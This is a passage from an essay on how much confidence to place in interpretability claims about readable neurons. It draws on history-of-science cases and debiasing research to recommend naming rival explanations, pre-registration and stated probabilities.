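The measurements so far give good reason to think that neurons are more readable than most researchers believed, but much weaker reason to think that nearly all of them are clean or that reading them will explain a model. Cammarata calls his view a working hypothesis, but weeks before the technical results appeared, an OpenAI employee wrote that people might remember it as a major moment in scientific history. Money is also involved. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*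 reports that OpenAI has discussed buying Goodfire or working with it. The researchers who spent years on autoencoders have their own reasons to prefer the older view.

### When early belief pays

Chemists could not detect atoms for most of the nineteenth century, but most of their best ideas depended on them. In 1874 Jacobus van 't Hoff proposed that a carbon atom's four bonds point to the corners of a tetrahedron. This explained why some substances exist in two mirror-image forms, and he predicted that certain compounds called allenes would too, which chemists confirmed in 1935. Ernst Mach and Wilhelm Ostwald, however, argued that atoms were at best a convenient fiction. Ostwald accepted that atoms exist in about 1909, after Jean Perrin's measurements of tiny grains jiggling in water matched what Einstein had calculated from the motion of molecules.

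People can also give up on a correct explanation too early. Several doctors had suspected that bacteria cause stomach ulcers, but in 1954 Eddy Palmer examined samples from more than 1,000 patients and found no bacteria. Interest faded until Barry Marshall and Robin Warren found the bacterium in the early 1980s. The philosopher Kevin Zollman later used this case to argue that scientists who share every result quickly may all abandon a good idea. In his simulations, communities with fewer connections between scientists settled on the better theory more often, though more slowly. Sarita Rosenstock, Justin Bruner and Cailin O'Connor found in 2017 that this holds only when the theories are hard to tell apart.

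Atoms are a misleading precedent for believing untested explanations, because people remember the ideas that proved correct. Sadi Carnot worked out the limit on the efficiency of steam engines in 1824 while wrongly thinking of heat as a fluid. A productive idea can therefore be false, and superposition may turn out to be another example, since it led researchers to build tools that they now use for other purposes. Larry Laudan distinguished accepting a theory from pursuing it. A researcher can spend ten years on an idea with odds of 1 to 20 if success would matter enough, and can state those odds in a grant application. The harm comes when readers treat the ten years of work as evidence that the idea is true.

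### Safeguards

Naming a rival explanation is one of the best-supported ways to reduce bias. In 1984 Charles Lord, Mark Lepper and Elizabeth Preston gave supporters and opponents of the death penalty two studies with conflicting results. People normally find fault with whichever study they dislike. Asking them to be fair made no difference, but the bias disappeared when they had to ask themselves whether they would have judged the study the same way if it had found the opposite. More elaborate procedures don't always work better. Mandeep Dhami and colleagues (2019) randomly assigned 50 intelligence analysts to work with or without a formal method for comparing hypotheses. Analysts who used the method often skipped steps, and it did not clearly reduce their bias.

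There is less evidence on whether it helps to state in advance what would make one give up an explanation. In a 1992 business exercise, Itamar Simonson and Barry Staw found that people were less likely to keep funding a failing product if they had set a minimum target beforehand. Scientific theories are harder to abandon than products, and the supporters of both theories of consciousness did not give them up after their predictions failed. Writing the condition down at least lets other people see if someone changes it.

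Turner and colleagues found in 2022 that 7 of 15 unfavourable trials of newer antidepressants had been published in journals with their results reported plainly, a much larger share than before. Tighter rules on trial registration probably helped, though a comparison over time can't prove it. Interpretability research has no such register, so readers can't tell how many features researchers examined before choosing the ones in their papers.

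Authors can also give a probability for each claim. In a forecasting tournament that American intelligence agencies funded, Barbara Mellers and colleagues (2014) found that about an hour's training in probability made people's forecasts roughly 10% more accurate. Steyvers and colleagues reworded a language model's explanations to match the model's confidence, and people became better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones. But forecasters improve partly because they soon find out when they were wrong. Someone who gives a "deception" label a probability of 80% may never learn whether that was too high, unless they also say which result would settle it and someone checks for that result.
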